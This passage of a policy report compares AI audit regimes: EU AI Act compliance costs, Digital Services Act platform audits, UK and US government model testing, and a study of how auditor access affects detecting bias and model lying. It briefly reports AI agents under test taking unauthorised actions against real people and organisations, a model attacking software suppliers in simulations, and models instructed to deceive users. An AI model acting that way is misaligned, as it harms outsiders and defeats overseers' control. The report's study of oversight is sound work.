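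ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, had argued that the high-risk rules were disproportionate for its members. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) welcomes the omnibus for addressing several of these concerns, but also lists gaps. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has mainly given itself more time. This criticism of the requirements is fair, since the omnibus left most of them in place. But the delay does help small companies if the standards arrive before the new deadline.

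### The dispute over costs

Estimates of the cost of compliance have varied widely since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. In its impact assessment that year, the Commission estimated that for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

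Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what companies already do. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that a quality management system would cost up to €330,000 to build from nothing and about €71,000 a year to maintain, or roughly €400,000 together. The study's researchers objected that the think tank had relied on upper estimates, which applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. A medical software company probably has most of such a system in place. Larkfield may have very little, so the higher figure is more plausible for a startup than for the average company. The simplified quality management system may therefore be the most valuable relief in the omnibus.

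Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a newer estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems and attributes it to the Commission. The article appeared on an AI news site, so it is weaker evidence than the Commission's own documents. The estimate covers incremental costs, which exclude what a company would have spent anyway. At the top of the range, Larkfield would pay about €1,000 per employee for its only product, while a competitor with 4,000 employees would pay about €10 per employee for a similar product.

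### The supply of certifiers

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025, but it is unclear how many they have designated. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) recorded that member states were late in designating authorities and certifiers. According to the final text of the omnibus, late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. BSI had a price list ready in 2025, but noted there that it was still working towards designation.

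The omnibus is meant to increase the supply of certification by using existing certifiers. A body that certifies medical devices, for example, can apply for designation under both the medical law and the AI Act with a single application, where the medical law provides for one. Such bodies may also examine the AI in those products before they are designated under the Act, if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by January 28, 2028. According to the omnibus's introductory text, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If that is a strict limit, the power will end about six months before the rules for AI in such products take effect, and a body whose application was still pending could not certify anyone when demand was highest.

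These shortcuts favour established certifiers over new ones, although a certifier can apply to cover only particular types of system. A small firm of machine-learning specialists could, for example, apply only for emotion-recognition software that analyses video. But biometrics is the only listed use that may need a notified body, so such a firm's market is small, and it will shrink further once standards let companies like Kestrin check their own products.

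### Access on request, as with medicines

The Act gives certifiers and officials a good deal of access but the public very little. In *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, Spina Alì and Yu (2021) conclude that the Act's first draft "unreasonably privileges" confidentiality over transparency. They argue that citizens cannot democratically control public decisions without access to the documents that public agencies hold. They propose a system of access on request, modelled on the regulation of medicines.

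A company that wants EU-wide approval for a new medicine sends its trial results to the European Medicines Agency. Anyone can later request these documents. The agency consults the company, removes what is commercially confidential and releases the rest. A company that wants more removed has to explain what harm the release would do. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision to release a trial report from PTC Therapeutics, which had objected without showing specifically how the release would damage its business.

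Under a similar scheme for AI, a researcher who suspected that Kestrin's software confused some groups of people could request the test results and a description of the training data. Kestrin could object to releasing its code or the names of its data suppliers, but it would have to give reasons, and an authority would decide. Most of Kestrin's file would probably stay private, because documents would be released only on request.

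The comparison with medicines has two weaknesses. First, a drug company usually has a patent, and for some years EU law also stops rivals from relying on its trial data to get their own products approved. AI companies have patented little, so releasing a document could harm them more. Second, the medicines agency holds the documents itself, while under the AI Act a private certifier often holds them or, in Larkfield's case, the company does. A right to request documents from public bodies would not cover these documents unless the Act also required companies to deposit them with an authority.

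Defenders of the present approach can reply that documents can be useful without being public. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act divides information about general-purpose models by audience. Authorities can get technical documentation, companies that build on the model get what they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The most sensitive material goes to the fewest people, who must keep it confidential, so a regulator can see more than any company would agree to publish.

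Gauci supports confidential disclosure but doubts that Article 78 secures it. He argues that authorities must show they strictly need information, while a company can cause long delays merely by calling it confidential. He would give companies 30 days to justify such a claim, after which the authority would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting. He also suggests an industry levy to fund secure facilities where experts could examine algorithms.

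His criticism goes too far in one respect. Article 78 limits what authorities may request and how they handle it, but it does not give Larkfield a right to refuse, and elsewhere the Act gives authorities full access to the documents and data they need. He is right that the Act has no fast procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary. A 30-day limit on settling them would solve that problem without revealing anything to competitors, so it seems a better first reform than public access to technical files.

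Confidential disclosure works only if officials have the time and skill to use what they receive. Outsiders who saw Kestrin's test results might notice a flaw that the certifier and the authority had both missed. Test results reveal much less to a rival than code or training data do. The EU could therefore let outsiders request the test results and keep the rest of the file confidential. Researchers would then have most of what they need to check a certifier's work.

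## The EU Digital Services Act: yearly audits of large platforms

The AI Act keeps most of a certifier's findings private, but another EU law, the *Digital Services Act*, already makes companies publish outside audits that cover their algorithms. Adopted in 2022, it regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules, including an audit at least once a year, apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and the second set in late 2025. Platforms were still publishing the third set on December 1, 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

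OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon have to undergo these audits too. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that its extra duties begin at the end of December. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, which sets binding rules for the audits, allows a year from then for the first audit report. OpenAI should therefore have its first report by the end of 2027, shortly before compulsory audits begin in Illinois.

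### Hiring the auditor and letting it in

Under Article 37, the platform selects the auditor and pays for the audit. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row, so the firms that did the first audits can stay until the 2030s. Illinois has no such limit. The firm that audits a platform's financial accounts may also do this audit.

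The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The Commission's regulation extends this access to computer systems, testing environments, staff and subcontractors, and forbids the platform from influencing the auditor's choice of methods. The auditor must keep what it learns confidential, even after the audit ends, but this duty may not impair the audit or the Act's rules on transparency and enforcement. The EU therefore gave the audit priority over secrecy, while Illinois left open which should prevail.

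Article 37 does not limit how many competitors one firm may audit. In the first round of audits, EY covered Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). EY therefore had a right to confidential material from four rival companies.

Platforms also pay the Commission a yearly levy for its supervision, in proportion to their number of EU users. The levy cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. A platform without a profit should owe nothing, but it still has to pay for the audit. This affects Wikipedia, which is run by a nonprofit foundation. It needs an audit because the Act's threshold is based on users, while the one in Illinois is based on revenue.

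### A complete report and a public one

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes unless the opinion is "positive". The platform then has a month to explain in writing how it will make the changes, or why it won't.

Under Article 42, the platform sends the Commission and a national regulator the audit report, its reply and its own assessment of the risks its service creates. It must publish these documents within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, and anything that would endanger its security, public security or its users, but it must still send the regulators the complete reports and its reasons for the removals.

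The European Commission tells platforms to redact only in exceptional cases, and to mark and justify each redaction. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its release could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act. It can find such redactions by comparing the full and redacted versions, but officials in Illinois will have only the redacted one.

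Because the Commission holds the complete reports, people can ask it for them. It refused one request for a platform's risk assessment by presuming that all such reports should stay secret, without assessing this one. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, inspected the report and took the preliminary view that the refusal was maladministration. The Commission maintained its position and added that secrecy protected the purpose of the independent audit. This argument is somewhat persuasive while an auditor is still working, but much less so after the platform has had to publish a version of the same report.

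### The audit of X's recommender system

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. The Commission's regulation describes how to audit one. The auditor first judges the platform's own controls, such as the checks its engineers make before changing the software. The auditor then examines the system through logs, documents and interviews, and analyses how its algorithms interact. The auditor should also run tests, for instance in a simulated environment, and the auditor's samples should reflect that different users see different things. For example, an auditor could set up accounts with different interests and compare what the system shows them.

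The advisory firm FTI Consulting (2024) carried out the first audit of X under the Act. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and to analyse how their recommender systems affect these risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

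FTI also criticised X's treatment of its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk. FTI gave negative conclusions on X's risk analysis and X's measures to reduce risk. It reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed.

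These findings are about how X analysed its recommender system, not about which posts the system favoured. FTI could reach them by comparing X's documents with the list of topics in the Act, without revealing anything about the code. X's published copy of the report describes the careers of FTI's team but leaves out their names and email addresses.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second audit it hired BDO, an accounting network, which gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. X had replaced a critical auditor after one year with a firm whose industry group had already advised its members to withhold such conclusions. The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence,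 but requiring the Commission's approval for early changes would make replacements like this one harder.

Other duties for recommender systems are easier to check. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language and offer a version that is not based on profiling the user. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors gave no negative opinions on these duties in the second round. In the first round, up to 25 percent of the opinions on individual parts of these rules were negative. Many platforms still say too little about how much weight each factor carries, the information their rivals would most like to have.

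### Who does the audits

Three of the Big Four accounting networks did 17 of the 19 first-round audits, or 89 percent, counting each audited service separately. PwC, the fourth, did none. Because Google used EY for all five of its services, it is also useful to count each company once, which puts the Big Four's share at 11 of 13 companies, or 85 percent.

| First-round auditor | Services | Companies |
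|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 5 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 3 |
| KPMG | 3 | 3 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 (X) | 1 |
| Holistic AI | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 |

Platforms published 23 reports in the second round. Albert found that only X and AliExpress, among the original 19 services, had changed auditors, so at least 16 services stayed with the Big Four. Of the four newcomers (Pornhub, Shein, Stripchat and XVideos), Pornhub used FTI. If the auditors of AliExpress and the other three newcomers are treated as unknown, the Big Four produced between 16 and 20 of the 23 reports, or 70 to 87 percent. The third round is too incomplete to count.

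The Commission tried to let specialist firms take part. A platform may hire several auditors, or a consortium whose members pool their expertise, but each member must be independent. Pellworth, the invented six-person audit firm, could therefore test a recommender system while a larger partner checked the paperwork. Most platforms still chose one large firm. Tech Policy Press points out that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms.

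The Act does not require audit reports to disclose the fee, and the Commission's list of what the audit contract must cover does not include it. Without prices, outsiders cannot tell whether smaller audit firms charge less or how large a financial burden an audit is for a platform like Wikipedia.

Firms outside the Big Four produced some of the harshest results. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. Wikipedia, which Holistic AI audited in both rounds, had the highest share of negative opinions in the second, at 23 percent, up from none in the first. But Holistic AI gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times. The cases are too few to show that smaller auditors are stricter.

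### Marked against their own benchmarks

Under the Commission's regulation, auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can say so, but the opinion is still "positive with comments" if the platform meets that benchmark. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness.

Albert gives an example of the effect. A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a launch needs an assessment, but they did not propose a threshold for "critical impact". A threshold would have let them judge whether a particular launch had needed one.

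Albert writes that the reports make it hard to work out the auditors' methods and evidence, and KPMG, itself an auditor, agrees that auditors disclosed their methods inconsistently. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined reports on nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. When a public report contains little detail, readers cannot always tell whether the auditor did little work or the platform removed a lot of material, which is a good reason for the Commission to insist on visible redactions.

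Auditors defend themselves partly by saying they lack guidance. KPMG says the rules on systemic risk are broad and open to interpretation, and asks for more direction. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, three KPMG staff, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), also see measurable progress, since the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11 to 6 percent between the first two rounds. These percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they improved when BDO withheld conclusions where FTI had given negative ones, even though X had refused to make the changes.

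The Commission has supplied some outside benchmarks. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting children, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with them. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push users to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. FTI rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant. The guidelines can't fully explain the verdict, since FTI had reached the same one a year earlier, but they make it easier to defend.

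Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, would not count any of these audits as third-party, because the auditor has a contract with the platform. They want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to examine platforms too. Article 40 partly allows this by giving academic researchers approved by a national regulator access to internal data. A platform concerned about its trade secrets has 15 days to object and must propose another way to provide suitable data. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The total of 30 days matches the limit Gauci proposed for secrecy claims under the AI Act.

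### Audits and fines

Nothing public shows that an audit has led to a fine. The Commission has fined three platforms under the Act, for a total of €870 million according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but that investigation began in 2023, before any auditor had reported. It fined Temu €200 million in 2026. KPMG notes that Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025.

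AliExpress received the largest fine, €550 million in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. Its first auditor, KPMG, had declined to give an opinion on those duties because the Commission was investigating them.

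KPMG was following advice from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and BDO also belong. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Daniel Holznagel, whom Albert cites, doubts that the Act allows auditors to withhold opinions because of an investigation. An auditor could instead limit its conclusion to the evidence it had examined. Auditors can give conclusions during an investigation, as FTI did for X.

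The audits may still help the Commission in ways the public cannot see, because it receives the complete reports and can use them to decide what to ask a platform. But KPMG traces the 15 investigations the Commission had opened by January 2026 to the Commission's own requests for information, of which it had sent 58. On December 4, 2026, the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the Act has worked. Albert wrote a year earlier that the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may stay silent during an investigation.

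## Government bodies that test models themselves

The platform audits in the EU gave one accounting firm a right to see confidential material from four competing companies. A government can avoid giving an outside firm this access by testing AI models with its own staff, who have no other clients and sell nothing to the developer. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute. The United States does it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026.

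### Testing by agreement

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 by administrative decision. No act of Parliament gave it the power to demand a model, so it at first relied on developers' consent. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. It also credits the institute with helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used, which gives developers a reason to cooperate.

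CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and reported that the center had renegotiated its earlier ones. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings, which few private auditors could enter.

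President Trump added a second route on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs several departments to design a voluntary framework for the models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. If Calder, the invented frontier developer, had a new model that might qualify, it could ask the government for a decision, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The framework must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property protection and the risk of disloyal insiders. Calder could also decline to take part, because the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

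Taxpayers fund both bodies, but Britain spends far more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies roughly $80 million for the British institute, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test. CAISSI has also lost staff. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also running the center.

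### What reaches the public

In 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of how well OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 could hack. Part of it used 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into software to find a hidden text. The harder tasks included working out how disguised malware operates and exploiting a flaw in how a program uses memory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports average success rates of 71.4 percent on expert tasks and 99 percent on the easier practitioner tasks.

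The AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5 in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The institute cautions that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows what the model could do to a poorly guarded network.

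These findings revealed very little that OpenAI would want to keep secret. The scores don't show the model's weights, how OpenAI trained it, or the steps it took on each task. A rival could have measured much of the same ability by buying ordinary access after the release. The institute has its own reasons to withhold the tasks and the model's working, because attackers could copy successful methods and developers might train later models on the answers. But readers who see only a score cannot check it, so they have to trust the institute, much as readers of METR's Anthropic assessment had to trust METR.

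The American center also used to publish its results. NIST lists an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a test of a model before its release, run jointly with the British institute. The center then stopped publishing, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on August 4 that the White House had also not disclosed the text of the executive order's testing framework or the measures it would use. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House still had not released the document.

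Governments have good reasons to classify a detailed account of how a model attacks a power station, but those reasons don't apply to the rules of the testing programme. A company deciding whether to buy Calder's model would benefit from knowing that the government had tested it, what the tests were for, and what they found in general terms. This information would not help Calder's rivals copy the model.

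### What the law does to an official who talks

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose the job. A private auditor who leaks them usually faces a lawsuit for breach of contract instead.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court strengthened this exemption in 2019. A company no longer has to prove that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm, at least if it keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Calder would be better protected than Lyft was when Seattle held its data. A separate exemption covers properly classified test results.

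Britain's Freedom of Information Act also exempts trade secrets, but officials must weigh the case for secrecy against the public interest in release. A separate exemption gives stronger protection to information given to the government in confidence. It applies when the supplier could successfully sue over the release, so a developer has good reason to put confidentiality terms in writing.

British criminal law is less complete. The Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes damaging disclosures about matters such as defence and security, and would cover some test results. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose a trade secret without authority for the benefit of a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. But Britain has no general equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act. Calder could still sue an official who passed its training methods to a British competitor,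 but the official might escape prosecution unless another offence applied, such as misconduct in public office.

The American protection also has gaps. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover most outside contractors, so the government has to bind them by contract. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act gives companies no right to sue over a violation, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their records. The 2026 executive order also creates no right a company could enforce against the government. If an official broke the framework's confidentiality terms, Calder would have to rely on its own agreement or on another law.

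These laws also cannot make officials forget what they have learned. Someone who has tested unreleased models from several companies would be a very attractive recruit for another developer. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit into government.

Penalties also do not prevent unintended failures. On July 28, 2026, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine hacking test. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. The report is about harm to outsiders, but a developer's secrets held by a public tester could leak by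 the same route. On October 1, the institute described changes to its security and the work that remained.

### When governments inspect for themselves

Other dangerous industries have already had to choose between public and private inspectors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine audit regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

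The researchers split each audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then scored each industry on conditions that might explain who does each job. Four of these conditions make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They measured sensitivity by the government's classification of the relevant documents.

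Public bodies did more of the work where failures could do serious damage and a few companies dominated the market. American aviation officials are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government only checks the auditors. A faulty radio does less damage than a faulty aircraft, and there are far too many types of radio for one agency to test.

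Stein and colleagues recommend combining public and private auditing for AI. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test for critical risks when the tester needs to look inside the model or handle sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight would do the simpler black-box tests and most audits of a company's governance and security. At Calder, officials might search the model's internal workings for signs of a dangerous ability, while an accounting firm checked that the company had followed its published safety framework. Illinois has already given checks of the latter kind to private auditors. Stein and colleagues propose funding the system with public money and industry fees.

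The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. It assumes that an audit system is effective when the auditor's strengths fit the conditions of the industry, and it describes how governments have divided the work so far. Governments may inspect nuclear plants themselves because officials do it better, or because an accident once made voters demand it, and nine cases are too few to tell which. The study is useful mainly as a list of things to consider, and it does not prove that public testing is safer.

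Its staffing estimates are also rough, as the researchers admit. They took the number of officials who audit each industry and scaled it to an AI industry worth $25 billion, the size of the US industry in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. CAISSI seems unable to afford even the lowest figure. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, its whole allocation would pay for 50.

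### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Government tests usually examine a finished or nearly finished model. In 2026 several proposals would have placed outsiders on site while the developer was still building the model. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, called for slower development, and the first step of its plan was for companies to take in "embedded evaluators" with employee-like access. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower overall pace at the frontier.

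An embedded evaluator can see decisions as people make them. At OpenAI in June, one might have been in the room when on-call employees advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. The arrangement also suits a company worried about leaks, because documents and weights can stay on its own machines, but the evaluator learns far more than someone who runs a fixed set of tests.

It therefore matters who employs the evaluators. Anthropic has begun with staff from METR, which also works with Anthropic's competitors. Public officials would be subject to the criminal penalties described above and would not need the company's goodwill to keep their jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at power plants on this principle. Inspectors who spend years working alongside the same company staff can start to adopt their views, so a regulator would need to move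 inspectors between companies, but this would spread knowledge of each company's secrets.

Amodei has some interest in the proposal, because Anthropic has already taken in evaluators voluntarily and a law would make its rivals accept the same cost and exposure. That does not make the proposal bad, but the law would affect competition. A developer with thousands of employees would hardly notice two or three evaluators, but they would be a large presence in a laboratory of thirty people. A law could limit the duty to the biggest developers, as Illinois did with audits, or have smaller ones share evaluators.

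### Access that a company can withdraw

A tester that needs a developer's consent has to keep the developer willing to cooperate. Calder could refuse a test, offer too little time, or stop cooperating after an unwelcome report. The tester might then soften its findings to keep its access, without anyone asking it to. METR has the same weakness, and testers employed by the government would still have it if they relied on consent.

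Defenders of voluntary access can point to its results. More than 40 American evaluations took place without a law requiring them, and developers handed over models with their safeguards removed, which they might have resisted if a statute had listed exactly what they had to provide. The British institute has still published unfavourable findings about developers' models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

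This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work with companies that want to cooperate. It doesn't cover developers that decline to take part, which may be the ones that most need testing. A government could keep the present agreements and hold in reserve a legal power to demand access, as the EU has done by giving its AI Office that power over general-purpose models. Companies could still offer more than the minimum, but they could no longer refuse access altogether.

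### Pressure from industry and from politicians

NIST describes its center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing. The center helps companies improve their products and also evaluates those products, and people who do both can come to treat the companies as customers. The British government has a similar conflict of interest, because it counts on AI for economic growth and also employs the people who may find that a model is dangerous.

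The more immediate worry in Washington, according to critics, is that the White House could alter or bury CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

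Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. That may be true, but a larger budget would not reassure anyone who suspects that politicians edit the results. Publishing would do more to reassure them, but the center stopped publishing before these reports appeared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal to strengthen the executive order, objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Congress could give the center's director a fixed term and require a short public summary of every completed test, listing what officials left out and why. The center could still change a summary's wording under pressure, but a missing summary would be easy to spot.

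### Free tests and private auditors

When a government tests models for free, it subsidises audits in kind, which can hurt firms that sell the same service. If it will test Calder's model for dangerous abilities, Calder has less reason to pay a private evaluator, and a new evaluator loses a possible first client. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new programme in which NIST will grade models in selected areas on data that only it holds. Stein and colleagues would leave standardised tests of this kind, among other work, to a private market.

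So far the British institute seems to have helped private evaluators at least as much as it has competed with them. It built the advanced tasks in its GPT-5.5 evaluation with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, and Irregular is one of the few specialised evaluators of frontier AI. A firm can write a good test without seeing the model, so the institute can use private expertise without sharing the secret with more people. The institute also gives away software, including a tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough. Pellworth, the invented audit firm with six employees, could use that tool to reduce its computing costs.

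Governments also test only a small part of what auditors examine. Both bodies concentrate on the most capable models and on dangers such as hacking and weapons. Larkfield will still have to pay someone like Pellworth to check its hiring model for bias, while taxpayers fund tests for some of the richest companies in the world. Charging frontier developers for the tests would correct that, and private evaluators would no longer have to compete with a free service.

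## Testing a model without handing it over

Developers worry about what a tester will learn from their model, whether the tester is a government official or a private auditor. A developer can show the tester less, or use technical methods that run the test while hiding the model. Choosing between these options requires some idea of how much limited access weakens an audit.

### What access is worth

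*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, argued that auditors who can see inside a model can use stronger tests. These auditors can also run some ordinary tests more efficiently, for example by automating the search for inputs that make the model misbehave. It remained unclear how much each additional level of access would help.

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that gives a verdict based on whatever information it receives from the audited model. They varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind that answer, and then the hidden layers, the stages of calculation inside the model, starting with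 the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers and deliberately made some much less fair than others. The probes used 4 to 100 queries and had 500 to 200,000 parameters. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3.

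This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in a model's answers. If Pellworth, the invented six-person audit firm, wants to know whether Larkfield's hiring model gives men higher scores, it needs the model's scores on many applications more than it needs the model's weights.

Another task involved a dishonest developer who receives one query but returns the model's answer to a different one, perhaps to hide a biased decision. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. They chose substitute queries that resembled the originals and that the model answered with similar confidence. The probe's score is the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

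Auditors who saw only final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their probe was. Access to the raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the query by 0.05. The average with full access was still only about 0.7, although this includes probes given a single query per model. With a cruder substitution, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

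The last task was to detect when language models lie. It used four models that anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the model had an instruction, hidden from the probe, to either answer truthfully or deceive the user. One model, instructed to deceive a user who asked whether Bishkek was a city, replied that it was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 such transcripts, each labeled as honest or a lie.

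The first hidden layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

### When more data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If a curve includes one point with deep access and little data and another with shallow access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

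For Mistral, the smallest of the four language models, a probe that saw the replies and the word probabilities scored 0.883 after learning from 3,000 transcripts. A probe that also saw one hidden layer scored 0.884 after learning from only 180. A developer that refused to reveal the hidden layer could therefore make up for it by giving the auditor about 17 times as many transcripts, with nearly the same score.

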